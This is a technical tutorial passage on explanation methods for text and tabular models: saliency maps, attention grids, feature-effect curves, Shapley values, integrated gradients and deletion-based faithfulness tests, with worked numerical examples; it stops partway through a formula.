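# Saliency, attention maps and feature-effect plots for text and tabular models

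## The models, the displays and the questions they answer

Saliency maps, attention maps and feature-effect plots show what a machine-learning model's predictions depend on. Most are post-hoc methods, meaning that software computes numbers from a model that has already been trained and draws them as coloured words, a grid or a curve. The alternative is to fit a model simple enough to read directly, and the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* gives linear regression and small decision trees as examples. A neural network can't be read this way because one prediction can take millions of multiplications, too many for anyone to follow by hand.

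Colouring the influential parts of an input became popular with image classifiers and then spread to text. Feature-effect curves come from statistics, where data are usually in tables. People now apply both methods well outside their original settings, and it is far from obvious that the pictures mean the same thing there.

### Three example models

A sentiment classifier takes text, such as a film review, and returns a score for "positive" and a score for "negative". Suppose it receives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and predicts "positive". Someone checking the model would want to know whether that prediction depended on "superb" or on some irrelevant word.

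A question answering model takes a question and a passage. Given the passage "The bridge opened in 1932, nine years after work began" and the question "When did the bridge open?", it should return "1932". Some models extract the answer from the passage, while others generate new wording. In both cases, a user may want to see which part of the passage, if any, the answer is based on.

The third model works on a table with one row per loan applicant and one column per feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a typical case, in which an ensemble of decision trees uses 14 columns to predict the probability that an applicant will default. Two of the columns, income and debt-to-income ratio, have a correlation of 0.71. A lender might ask why one applicant got a bad score, while a regulator is perhaps more likely to ask how the predictions change with income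 across all applicants.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Only a few of its parts matter for explanation methods.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vaswani and colleagues' English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model stores a learned vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which had 512 numbers in their base model. It adds a second vector to the embedding to encode the token's position, because nothing else in the architecture represents word order.

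The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer lets information flow between tokens by self-attention. From each token's current vector the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence, and divides by the square root of the key's length, d_k. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive shares that add up to one. These shares are the attention weights, and the output for the token is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by them. For all tokens at once:

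Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Suppose the layer is updating "superb" and attends to only three tokens. If the scaled scores are 2 for "acting", 1 for "is" and 0 for "superb", softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the weight falls on the value vector of "acting". A weight is the same whether the vector it multiplies is large or tiny.

Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel with different learned matrices, and each copy is called a head. The part of the 2017 model that processed the source sentence had six layers of eight heads, so one sentence produced 48 sets of attention weights. Models that generate text from left to right block attention to later tokens, which leaves almost half of each set at zero.

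A residual connection adds each layer's input to its output, so much of a token's earlier content reaches later layers without passing through the attention weights. Attention also mixes content between positions, and this mixing accumulates across layers. By the fifth layer, the vector at the position of "superb" contains material from "acting", "but" and the rest of the sentence, so a large weight on that position no longer means a large weight on that word.

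After its last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write the logit of output y as hᵀW_y in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. This is the dot product of the final vector h and a learned vector for y. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods explain a single number, which for a classifier is often the logit of one class.

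### What each display shows

A token saliency map shows the input text with each token coloured by a score for how much it mattered to one prediction. If the scores are signed, a sensible map of the film review might show "superb" in strong green and "thin" in red, with pale colours elsewhere. Some methods give only the size of the effect. For example, the simplest gradient score in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) is a sum of squares, which can't be negative. On such a map, "superb" and "thin" could look equally bright although they push the prediction in opposite directions. A reader can't tell the two kinds of map apart unless the caption explains the colours.

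An attention map is a grid with the tokens listed along both sides. Each row represents a token the layer is updating, each column represents a token it draws from, and the shade of each cell shows the attention weight. The weights in each row add up to one. A grid usually covers one head in one layer, so anyone who prints one has either chosen it from dozens or averaged several. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might also make models more interpretable, and they printed examples of heads that seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. Researchers went on to have a long dispute about whether the grids explain predictions.

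For the credit model, a partial dependence (PD) plot has income on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the average predicted probability of default when software sets every applicant's income to that value. Analysts often also draw this curve for individual applicants, which is called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot has the same horizontal axis, but its curve shows effects relative to the average and is therefore centred on zero. It adds up small changes in prediction, each measured only on applicants whose income is already close to that value. The PD and ALE curves can differ a good deal when columns are correlated, because PD then relies on combinations of values that hardly any applicant has.

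### One prediction or many, importance or effect

The coloured review and the attention grid are local explanations, meaning they concern one input. PD and ALE curves are global explanations, which describe a model's average behaviour over a dataset. An ICE curve is local, but the average of all ICE curves is the PD curve. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out that averaging the scores from most local methods over many inputs also gives a global summary. Using a global curve to explain an individual case is riskier, because a PD curve that falls with income doesn't guarantee that a higher income would have helped any particular applicant.

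*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) also distinguishes importance, which ranks features by how relevant they were for the prediction, from effect, which describes how a change in a feature changes the prediction. Palar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function f(x₁, x₂) = sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁, where both inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. They measure importance by the standard deviation of each feature's PD curve, which is about 1.02 for x₁ and 0.44 for x₂. These scores show that x₁ is more important, but they don't show that both curves rise. Replacing f with −f would make both curves fall without changing the scores.

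Signed token saliency shows which way "superb" pushed this prediction relative to a reference, but not what would happen if the reviewer had written "decent". A feature-effect curve does show the effect of such a change, for one feature at a time.

### The Shapley value

One form of attribution recurs often enough, for text and tables alike, to serve as a point of reference. A Shapley value is one feature's share of the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine that the features enter a room in random order and that the prediction changes a little at each arrival. A feature's Shapley value is the change at its own arrival, averaged over all possible orders. If there are d features and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in the set S are present, the value for feature i is

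φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* illustrates the result with a flat that a model prices at €300,000 when the average prediction is €310,000. A nearby park might contribute +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the second-floor location nothing and a ban on cats −€50,000, which together make up the missing €10,000. An exact calculation needs the prediction for all 2ᵈ sets of features, so beyond about 20 features software generally has to approximate. SHAP, the framework that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, includes several ways of doing so.

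A positive Shapley value for income means that this applicant's income raised the prediction relative to the reference. It doesn't mean that a higher income would raise the prediction. The choice of reference can also change the value. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). If the reference point, which supplies the values for "absent" features, is (0, 0), each feature gets a Shapley value of ½. If it is (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Both calculations are correct for the same model and prediction.

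### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing to people without accurately reflecting the model's actual reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the first property plausibility and the second faithfulness.

They illustrate the gap with an invented heat map for text, which colours random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. In the film review, a correct "positive" might come with "acting" and "superb" coloured, which most readers would find plausible. Users would even make better decisions with this system, since coloured punctuation reliably signals a wrong answer. The system would therefore succeed in a user study that measured only people's performance, even though the colours have no connection to how the model computed its output.

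Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. The same objection applies to comparing a heat map with words that human annotators marked as evidence. Sarpong and Commey point out that a map can get a perfect score by highlighting the marked region even when the model relies on something outside it. To show the harm a false explanation can do, Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is persuasive but false.

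A common way to test a heat map is ablation, which removes the tokens with the highest scores and measures whether the prediction changes. This treats the heat map as a claim about the model that can be wrong. It also assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. Language routinely violates it. In "not bad", for example, neither word's contribution makes much sense alone.

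They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find an input on which it goes wrong. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. This seems right, but it means that a good result for one model or one kind of data is weak evidence about another.

### Pixels, tokens and columns

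Sarpong and Commey warn that properties of attribution methods observed in one type of data, whether images, text or tables, do not necessarily hold in the others. Much of the difficulty comes from differences in how a single input value can be changed.

Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a very small change in the input. Such a change makes sense for a pixel, since a slightly brighter pixel still belongs to a photograph, but no token lies a hundredth of the way from "superb" to "dreadful". *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) attributes this difference to light being continuous, and only rounded by digital storage, while words are discrete from the start. Software can still compute a gradient with respect to the embedding and move along a line between two embeddings, but the points on that line may be far from the embedding of any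 real word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) addresses this by choosing intermediate points that stay near actual words. In a table, income varies almost smoothly, the number of dependants moves in steps, and type of employment has no small changes at all. The model can be an obstacle too, since the output of an ensemble of ordinary decision trees is flat between the trees' thresholds and jumps at them, which makes its gradient zero nearly everywhere.

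Explanation methods also differ in how they remove a feature, one of three choices that *Explaining by Removing* (2020) uses to describe 26 methods. Even a single method may remove features differently for different data. Lundberg and Lee give the example of LIME, which approximates a model around one input with a simple linear model. For text, LIME sets a word's count to zero, and for images, it replaces a patch with the average of neighbouring patches. In a transformer, one could delete the token, replace its embedding with zeros or substitute a special mask token, but the model may never have seen some of these inputs in training. Madsen and colleagues addressed this problem by training their language model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked tokens, so it learned to treat a mask as "no information here". Training on next-token prediction alone doesn't teach a model anything equivalent. In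 tables, a removed value is usually replaced with one from other rows. When columns are correlated, as income and debt-to-income ratio are, this can produce an implausible applicant.

A feature-effect curve needs a feature whose values have a meaningful order. The feature must also mean the same thing in every row, because PD and ALE combine results across rows. An income column meets both requirements. A pixel has an ordered brightness scale, but the same pixel may show sky in one photograph and a face in the next. Text tokens meet neither requirement. A vocabulary may number "superb" 20,417 and "dreadful" 20,418, but the order is arbitrary, so a curve drawn over it would be meaningless. The third token of a review may also be "is" in one text and "terrible" in another. Drawing a feature-effect curve for text therefore requires constructing a quantity that all the texts share, such as their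 length or the number of times a given word occurs.

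## How token saliency is computed

Turning a prediction into coloured words takes six steps: choosing one number from the model's output, scoring each dimension of each token's embedding, reducing those scores to one per token, merging the pieces of split words, rescaling the results and assigning colours. Software usually does all of this in one call with a default for every step, so two maps of the same prediction can differ for reasons that have little to do with the model.

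### Choosing the number to explain

For a classifier, token saliency is usually computed from the logit of a class, its probability or the logarithm of that probability. Interpreto, a software library for explaining language models, offers all three and uses the logit by default, according to its *Saliency* documentation page. The choice matters because a class's probability depends on its logit relative to those of the other classes. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "positive" and "negative", and the word "acting" raises both logits by 3. A map of the "positive" logit would colour the word strongly, although the word does not change the probability of "positive".

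That seems to favour the probability, but it is awkward to use when the model is confident, because its gradient nearly vanishes. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits, and at p = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, chose to explain logits partly for this reason. They acknowledge that their method then misses parts of the model that promote an answer by suppressing other answers.

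Another option is to explain a model's preference for one answer over another. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does this for models that label a clinical risk HIGH or LOW. The number to explain is the log of the ratio between the total probability of all tokens that count as HIGH and the total probability of all tokens that count as LOW. Tokens with positive scores push the model towards HIGH, and those with negative scores push it towards LOW. This option is probably the clearest when there is an obvious alternative answer.

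### Five ways to score a token

Let f be the chosen number, eᵢ the embedding of token i, and eᵢⱼ the j-th number in that embedding. The simplest score is the length of the gradient, or gradient norm:

sᵢ = √( Σⱼ (∂f/∂eᵢⱼ)² )

The gradient norm measures how strongly f responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding, in the direction with the most effect. It is unsigned and requires one forward pass, which runs the model, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all tokens together.

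Gradient times input costs the same but gives a signed score:

sᵢ = Σⱼ eᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂eᵢⱼ

This is a linear estimate of how much f would fall if the token's embedding were reduced to zero. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), language model interpretability researchers later rediscovered the calculation and called it attribution patching.

Both scores fail where f is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and so are both scores, even though x is the only input. This is called saturation. A film review with a dozen words of praise might saturate a sentiment classifier similarly. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability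 Tool, warns that there is no simple way to tell a saturated token from an irrelevant one.

Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline e′ to the actual input e:

sᵢ = Σⱼ (eᵢⱼ − e′ᵢⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂eᵢⱼ dα

In the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in f. In general, the scores add up to f(e) − f(e′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over m points, each needing a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total every time.

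Occlusion needs no gradients. It removes one token and measures the change:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Scoring a text of n tokens takes n + 1 forward passes. Each score is signed and measures the effect of an actual change to the input, but only for one token at a time. In "a great, great film", removing either "great" might hardly change the model's output, so both could score close to zero.

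LIME fits its linear model to versions of the text with random sets of words removed, choosing the weights w that minimise

Σ_z π(z) · ( f(x_z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ )²

Here z records which words are kept (1) and which are removed (0), x_z is the remaining text, and π(z) gives more weight to texts closer to the original. Many implementations add a penalty that keeps the linear model small. The weight wᵢ is the signed score of word i, roughly its average effect across the sampled texts. The method needs one forward pass per sampled text, often hundreds or thousands in total. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial warns that the scores can be noisy on long inputs.

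### "Not good", by hand

A tiny model shows how much these methods can disagree. Let the embeddings of "not" and "good" be single numbers, a = 1 and b = 2, and let the sentiment score be f = b − 2ab. Then "good" alone scores 2, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores 2 − 4 = −2.

The gradients are ∂f/∂a = −2b = −4 and ∂f/∂b = 1 − 2a = −1, so the gradient norms are 4 and 1. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives −4 for "not" and −2 for "good". Occlusion, which replaces one word's input with zero at a time, gives −2 − f(0, 2) = −4 for "not" and −2 − f(1, 0) = −2 for "good".

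For integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, the path runs through the points (α, 2α). The gradient for "not" is −4α, which averages −2 along the path, and multiplying by a = 1 gives "not" a score of −2. The gradient for "good" is 1 − 2α, which falls from +1 to −1 and averages zero, so "good" gets a score of 0.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum | Signed? | Passes for one map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
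| Gradient norm | 4 | 1 | 5 | no | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | −4 | −2 | −6 | yes | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −2 | 0 | −2 | yes | m forward, m backward |
| Occlusion | −4 | −2 | −6 | yes | n + 1 forward |
| LIME, weight halved for each missing word | −2.67 | −0.67 | −3.33 | yes | 1 forward per sampled text |

Only the integrated gradients add up to the change being explained, f(x) − f(0) = −2. Gradient times input and occlusion both assign the full interaction, −2ab = −4, to each word, while integrated gradients split it into −2 for each. "Good" also contributes +2 by itself, which cancels its half of the interaction and leaves it with an integrated gradient of 0.

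The zero for "good" is therefore a balance between two effects, and deleting the word would move the score from −2 to 0. A coloured map would still leave it blank, just as it would a comma. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial says to expect the model's confidence to drop when a token with a positive score is removed and to rise when a token with a negative score is removed. This is true by definition for occlusion but only a rule of thumb for integrated gradients.

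The Shapley values here are also −2 and 0, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

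LIME's scores depend on the weighting π. If all four possible texts count equally, LIME also gives −2 and 0, though the scores for a longer text might not add up so neatly. As the weighting concentrates on texts with only one word missing, the scores move towards −4 and −2. This setting, which many users never look at, can therefore determine whether "good" appears neutral or negative.

The result of integrated gradients also depends on the number of points. With m evenly spaced points ending at the input itself, the total in this example is −2 − 4/m. Using one point gives exactly gradient times input, using 20 gives −2.2, and getting within 5% of the limit of −2 takes 40.

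### From vectors to colours

Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so each token starts with a long list of scores. Summing the scores preserves completeness, as Mersha and Kalita (2026) point out in *Explainable AI*, but taking their L2 norm does not. If two dimensions contribute +3 and −3, their sum is 0 and their norm is about 4.2. The sum correctly gives the net effect, while the norm shows that the token had some influence. A saliency map can show only one of the two, and captions often don't specify which.

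The next step is to combine the scores of a split word's pieces. Suppose the tokenizer splits "superb" into "super", which scores +0.6, and "b", which scores −0.2. The word's score is then 0.4 by addition, 0.2 by averaging and 0.6 by taking the maximum. Interpreto displays whole words and averages their pieces' scores by default. Averaging tends to shrink the scores of rare words, since tokenizers split them into more pieces, and it breaks completeness. LIME avoids this step by scoring whole words from the start, but this makes its scores hard to compare with those of gradient methods.

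Software then rescales the scores, commonly by dividing them by the largest absolute value. This gives the strongest token in every text the strongest colour, so a map whose highest score was 0.02 looks as vivid as one whose highest score was 2. Mersha and Kalita instead divide by the sum of the absolute scores, which turns each score into a share of the total. With either method, colours can't be compared between texts.

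Colour scales also differ. The Learning Interpretability Tool uses shades of purple for unsigned scores and red to green for signed ones. Most displays also leave out some tokens. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) hide tokens that score below 8% of the maximum but always keep the top three. The clinical maps omit the fixed text that wraps a chat prompt, even though it is part of the model's input. These omissions make a map easier to read, but they can hide high scores. In one of Mersha and Kalita's examples, integrated gradients put excessive weight on the special marker at the start of the input, which is not a word.

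### Why text makes this harder

For text, the path used by integrated gradients often starts from the zero vector, which is not a real token, and passes through points that match no real word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid input, unlike the black image they use as a baseline for pictures. They argue that it works anyway because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms.

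That argument dates from 2017 and may be weaker for current models. As Jantsch and colleagues describe, a modern attention layer first normalises its input by rescaling each vector to a standard length. The first attention layer therefore receives nearly the same input one tenth of the way along the path as at the end. Much of the change may occur in the stretch closest to zero, where evenly spaced points are likely to miss it.

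No rule fully settles the choice of baseline, either. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal of its own and has a model score close to zero. In the "not good" model, if a mask token has the embedding 0.5, two masks in a row score f = 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, the same as two zero vectors. Integrated gradients from the masks give −1.25 for "not" and −0.75 for "good". The attributions add up to −2 with either baseline, but the one for "good" is clearly negative from the masks and zero from the zero vectors.

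In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) object to integrated gradients partly because of this dependence on the baseline. Their own score multiplies an attention-based measure of information flow by a weighted sum of two terms. The first is the curvature of the output with respect to a token's embedding, which can be large even where the gradient is zero. The second is the change in the model's predicted probabilities when a mask replaces the token, so someone still has to decide how to mask. The curvature term, as they define it, covers only how a token's embedding interacts with itself. It is therefore zero for both words in "not good", where all the curvature comes from the product of the two.

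Deletion has a different problem, because it can make a sentence clumsier and it shifts the position of every later token. Without its second "is", the film review reads "The plot is thin but the acting superb", so any change in the score combines the loss of the word's meaning with the effect of the clumsier wording.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the gap in the sentence by averaging over everything that could have stood there. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of the token at position i is

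Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / Σ_v P(r | p with v at position i) · P(v at position i | the rest of p) ]

where v runs through the whole vocabulary. Most language models predict only from left to right, so they don't directly supply the probability of v given the words on both sides. Bayes' rule provides it: multiply the probability of v given the earlier words by the probability of the later words given v, then rescale so that the results add up to one.

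A positive score means that the actual token makes the response more likely than a typical replacement would. This differs from importance in the usual sense, because a token that is easy to guess from the rest of the prompt scores near zero, however much the response depends on it. Almost all the weight in the average falls on that same token. The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a prompt of 20 tokens, it requires scoring the response for a million different prompts. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven short prompts and eight models, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters.

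In one case, a negative score helped fix a prompt. A small Llama model gave a garbled answer to a prompt that began with the label "Passage", which the tokenizer had split into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and the calculation identified "entence" as a better token in its place. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a coherent answer, and changing it to "Passentence" produced the same answer.

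### Following a score through the layers

The methods so far treat the network as a single function from embeddings to output, but the same formulas can also start from an intermediate layer. In layer-wise integrated gradients, eᵢ is the vector at position i in a given layer, and the gradient is computed only through the layers above it. Mersha and Kalita do this for every layer of several classifiers, with 50 points and a baseline of zero, and then combine the results with gradients of the attention weights. Each layer has its own set of scores, so a 12-layer model yields 12 maps and requires about 12 times as much computation.

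Attention in the lower layers mixes information from different tokens, so a high score at the position of "superb" in a middle layer reflects other tokens as well as that word.

Target propagation, a method from Jantsch and colleagues, starts with the learned vector that the model uses to compute the answer's logit. It sends this vector backward through the layers, with the attention weights and other internal quantities fixed at the values they had when the model ran. This produces a vector tᵢ for each input token, and the token's score is the dot product eᵢ · tᵢ, where eᵢ is the token's embedding. The whole map takes one forward and one backward pass.

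Wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the method has to divide the credit between them. By default, it gives half to the content being passed along and half to the mechanism that controls how much of it passes. For a simple product, this is the same even split that integrated gradients gave for −2ab.

The method gives up some accuracy for speed. Its simplified treatment of softmax loses about 2.3% of the total in each layer. Across 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap between the summed scores and the logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. This is an improvement but still far from completeness.

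### Maps for generated text

A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a model that generates text makes one for each output token, and each prediction has its own saliency map. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to draw these maps for a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. Most of the score for "und" fell on "and", and most of the score for "Morgen" fell on "morning". The method needed 100 to 1,000 points because the network was so nonlinear.

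Together the maps form a grid, with input tokens along one side and output tokens along the other. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents this grid as an interactive heat map, with a choice of gradient, integrated-gradient or occlusion scores. The grid works well for a sentence, but a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer would fill a million cells, so people usually want one score per prompt token.

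The simplest solution is to average. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) computes a map for the logit of each generated token and takes the mean over all steps:

sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ sᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾

where T is the number of generated tokens. An average like this gives every output token the same say, so in the answer "The bridge opened in 1932" the map for "the" counts as much as the map for "1932". It also covers only the prompt. Each generated token becomes input for the next one, and the method discards the scores of those tokens.

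Alternatively, one can combine the outputs before computing any scores. The log-probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is a sum over its tokens:

F = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so for gradient times input, a single backward pass from the sum F gives the sum of the separate maps. The same is true of integrated gradients but not of gradient norms, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel before the norm is computed. Summing also gives more weight to longer parts of the output. If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and then a three-token answer, a map of F mostly reflects the reasoning.

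*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains F with only two forward passes and one backward pass. The first forward pass uses the original prompt, and the second replaces the tokens under study with end-of-sequence markers. Both score the same fixed response. At each operation, the backward pass uses the slope between the two runs (the change in output divided by the change in input), whereas ordinary gradients use the slope at a single point. If two inputs to a product both change, each gets half of their joint effect. The signed scores add up exactly to the difference between the two runs. Applied to "not good" with zeros as the reference, these rules also give −2 and 0, without following a path.

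But an exact total doesn't make the individual shares unique. Sundararajan and colleagues had criticised earlier methods based on such slopes because two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores, and this criticism seems to apply here too. For example, if f = abc, with every input at 1 and a reference of 0, a network that first multiplies a by b gets an even split of ¼ to a, ¼ to b and ½ to c. If it first multiplies b by c, a gets the ½ instead. Integrated gradients give each input a third in both cases.

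Saliency maps also reveal less about the prompt when a model reasons at length before answering. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an existing attribution method to trace the final answers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to find facts scattered through a long text. As the model's reasoning grew longer, the share of the score assigned to that reasoning rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the model answered directly, 26% of the relevant prompt tokens were among the top-scoring tenth, compared with fewer than 10% when it reasoned first. The maps weren't exactly wrong, since the answer did come straight from the last few lines of reasoning, but they gave little indication of which facts in the prompt had mattered.

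Their method, FlashTrace, therefore works in hops. It first scores everything before the answer. Then it treats the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by their scores from the first hop, and measures what influenced them. If the first hop gives 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second gives 30% of the reasoning's share to the prompt, the prompt's total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%. The other 63% stays on the reasoning unless there are more hops. Pan and colleagues used only one extra hop in their main experiments, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes the method as following indirect influence through a limited number of steps. FlashTrace scores can't be negative, so they don't show which tokens counted against the answer.

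The main gain is speed. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token output one token at a time. FlashTrace treats the whole output as one target and took less than 20 seconds for an output of that length. Liang and colleagues don't need hops if they explain the full response, because the response includes the reasoning. But they are then answering a different question, about what in the prompt made the entire text likely.

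Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over many rounds, rather than generating text from left to right. Aswal and Hudelot apply layer-wise integrated gradients to one of these models, with the masked prompt as the baseline, and obtain a separate map for each layer and round. In one hand-picked example, the task was to decide whether "channel" has the same sense in two sentences, one of which mentioned the English Channel. Both occurrences of "channel" had the highest scores. "France" counted against the correct answer in the lowest layers and in favour of it from the middle layers on.

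They also compute maps for a correct and an incorrect answer and subtract the second from the first. The result is a valid map of the model's preference for the correct answer over the incorrect one. Words that make both answers equally more likely, such as formatting instructions, cancel out.

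## Testing saliency on text classifiers

The usual test of a saliency map is ablation, which deletes the highest-scoring words. If "superb" has the top score in the film review but deleting it barely changes the prediction, then either the map is wrong or the rest of the review was enough for the same prediction. Deletion tests have always had this ambiguity, and researchers have since added tests in which they know the right answer in advance.

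### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text models, uses two deletion measures. Let p be the probability of the model's original prediction, x the text and R the set of tokens with the highest scores:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Suppose p is 0.95 for the full review, 0.40 without "superb" and 0.90 when "superb" is the whole text. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency means those words were nearly enough to produce it.

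Later work often redefines the scores, so readers can't tell from the names whether a high or low score is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies both measures to generated sentences, and under its definitions a faithful method has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. It also describes a limitation that matters less for classifiers, which is that a language model can often write plausible text from memory after the relevant source sentence is removed.

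A deletion curve extends the test by removing tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and plotting the model's output at each step. A smaller area under the curve is better. Sarpong and Commey describe the reverse for images, an insertion curve, which starts from a blurred picture and adds the highest-scoring parts first. Researchers still rely on such curves for recent models. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), the method CAGE beat a simpler form of attribution in all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average. The evidence that CAGE is more faithful therefore depends on how well the deletion test measures faithfulness.

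Another version of the test counts how many tokens must be removed before the predicted label changes. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) applies this test to BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, on SST2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews. The label changed after 61% of the tokens were removed in random order, 50% in the order given by gradient norms, 38% with integrated gradients and 22% with SHAP. SHAP has a built-in advantage because it computes its scores by removing tokens, as the test does.

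### Deleted text is unlike training text

The main objection to deletion tests, which also applies to occlusion, is that the shortened text is unlike the training data, so the strange wording may cause part of the change in the model's output. The problem may be worse for sufficiency tests, because a few isolated words look even less like a review. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* cites earlier work in which models stayed highly confident with most of their input removed.

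One reply is to delete the words from the training data too and retrain the model, so that gaps are normal inputs for it. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) note in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* that the original version of this test can fail to identify all the important tokens, and that a later version fixes this only by retraining many times, which takes a lot of compute. Retraining also produces a new model, so the test no longer applies to the original model that needed explaining.

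Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler kind of deletion in 2024. Their soft perturbation treats each token's score sᵢ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token's embedding. Otherwise it sets the embedding to zero. The test then measures the Hellinger distance between the model's output probabilities before and after, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

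soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀

D_keep is the distance when tokens are kept with probability sᵢ, D_remove is the distance when they are kept with probability 1 − sᵢ, and D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. High values are good for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this scheme. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more words, and keeping more words usually brings the output closer to the original. On IMDb, a dataset of full-length film reviews, the scheme kept an average of 80 words for Llama 3.1 8B when the scores were random, compared with 18 for integrated gradients. Random scores beat every established method in that comparison, with a soft sufficiency of 0.132 against 0.089 for integrated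 gradients.

Their correction raises each score to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

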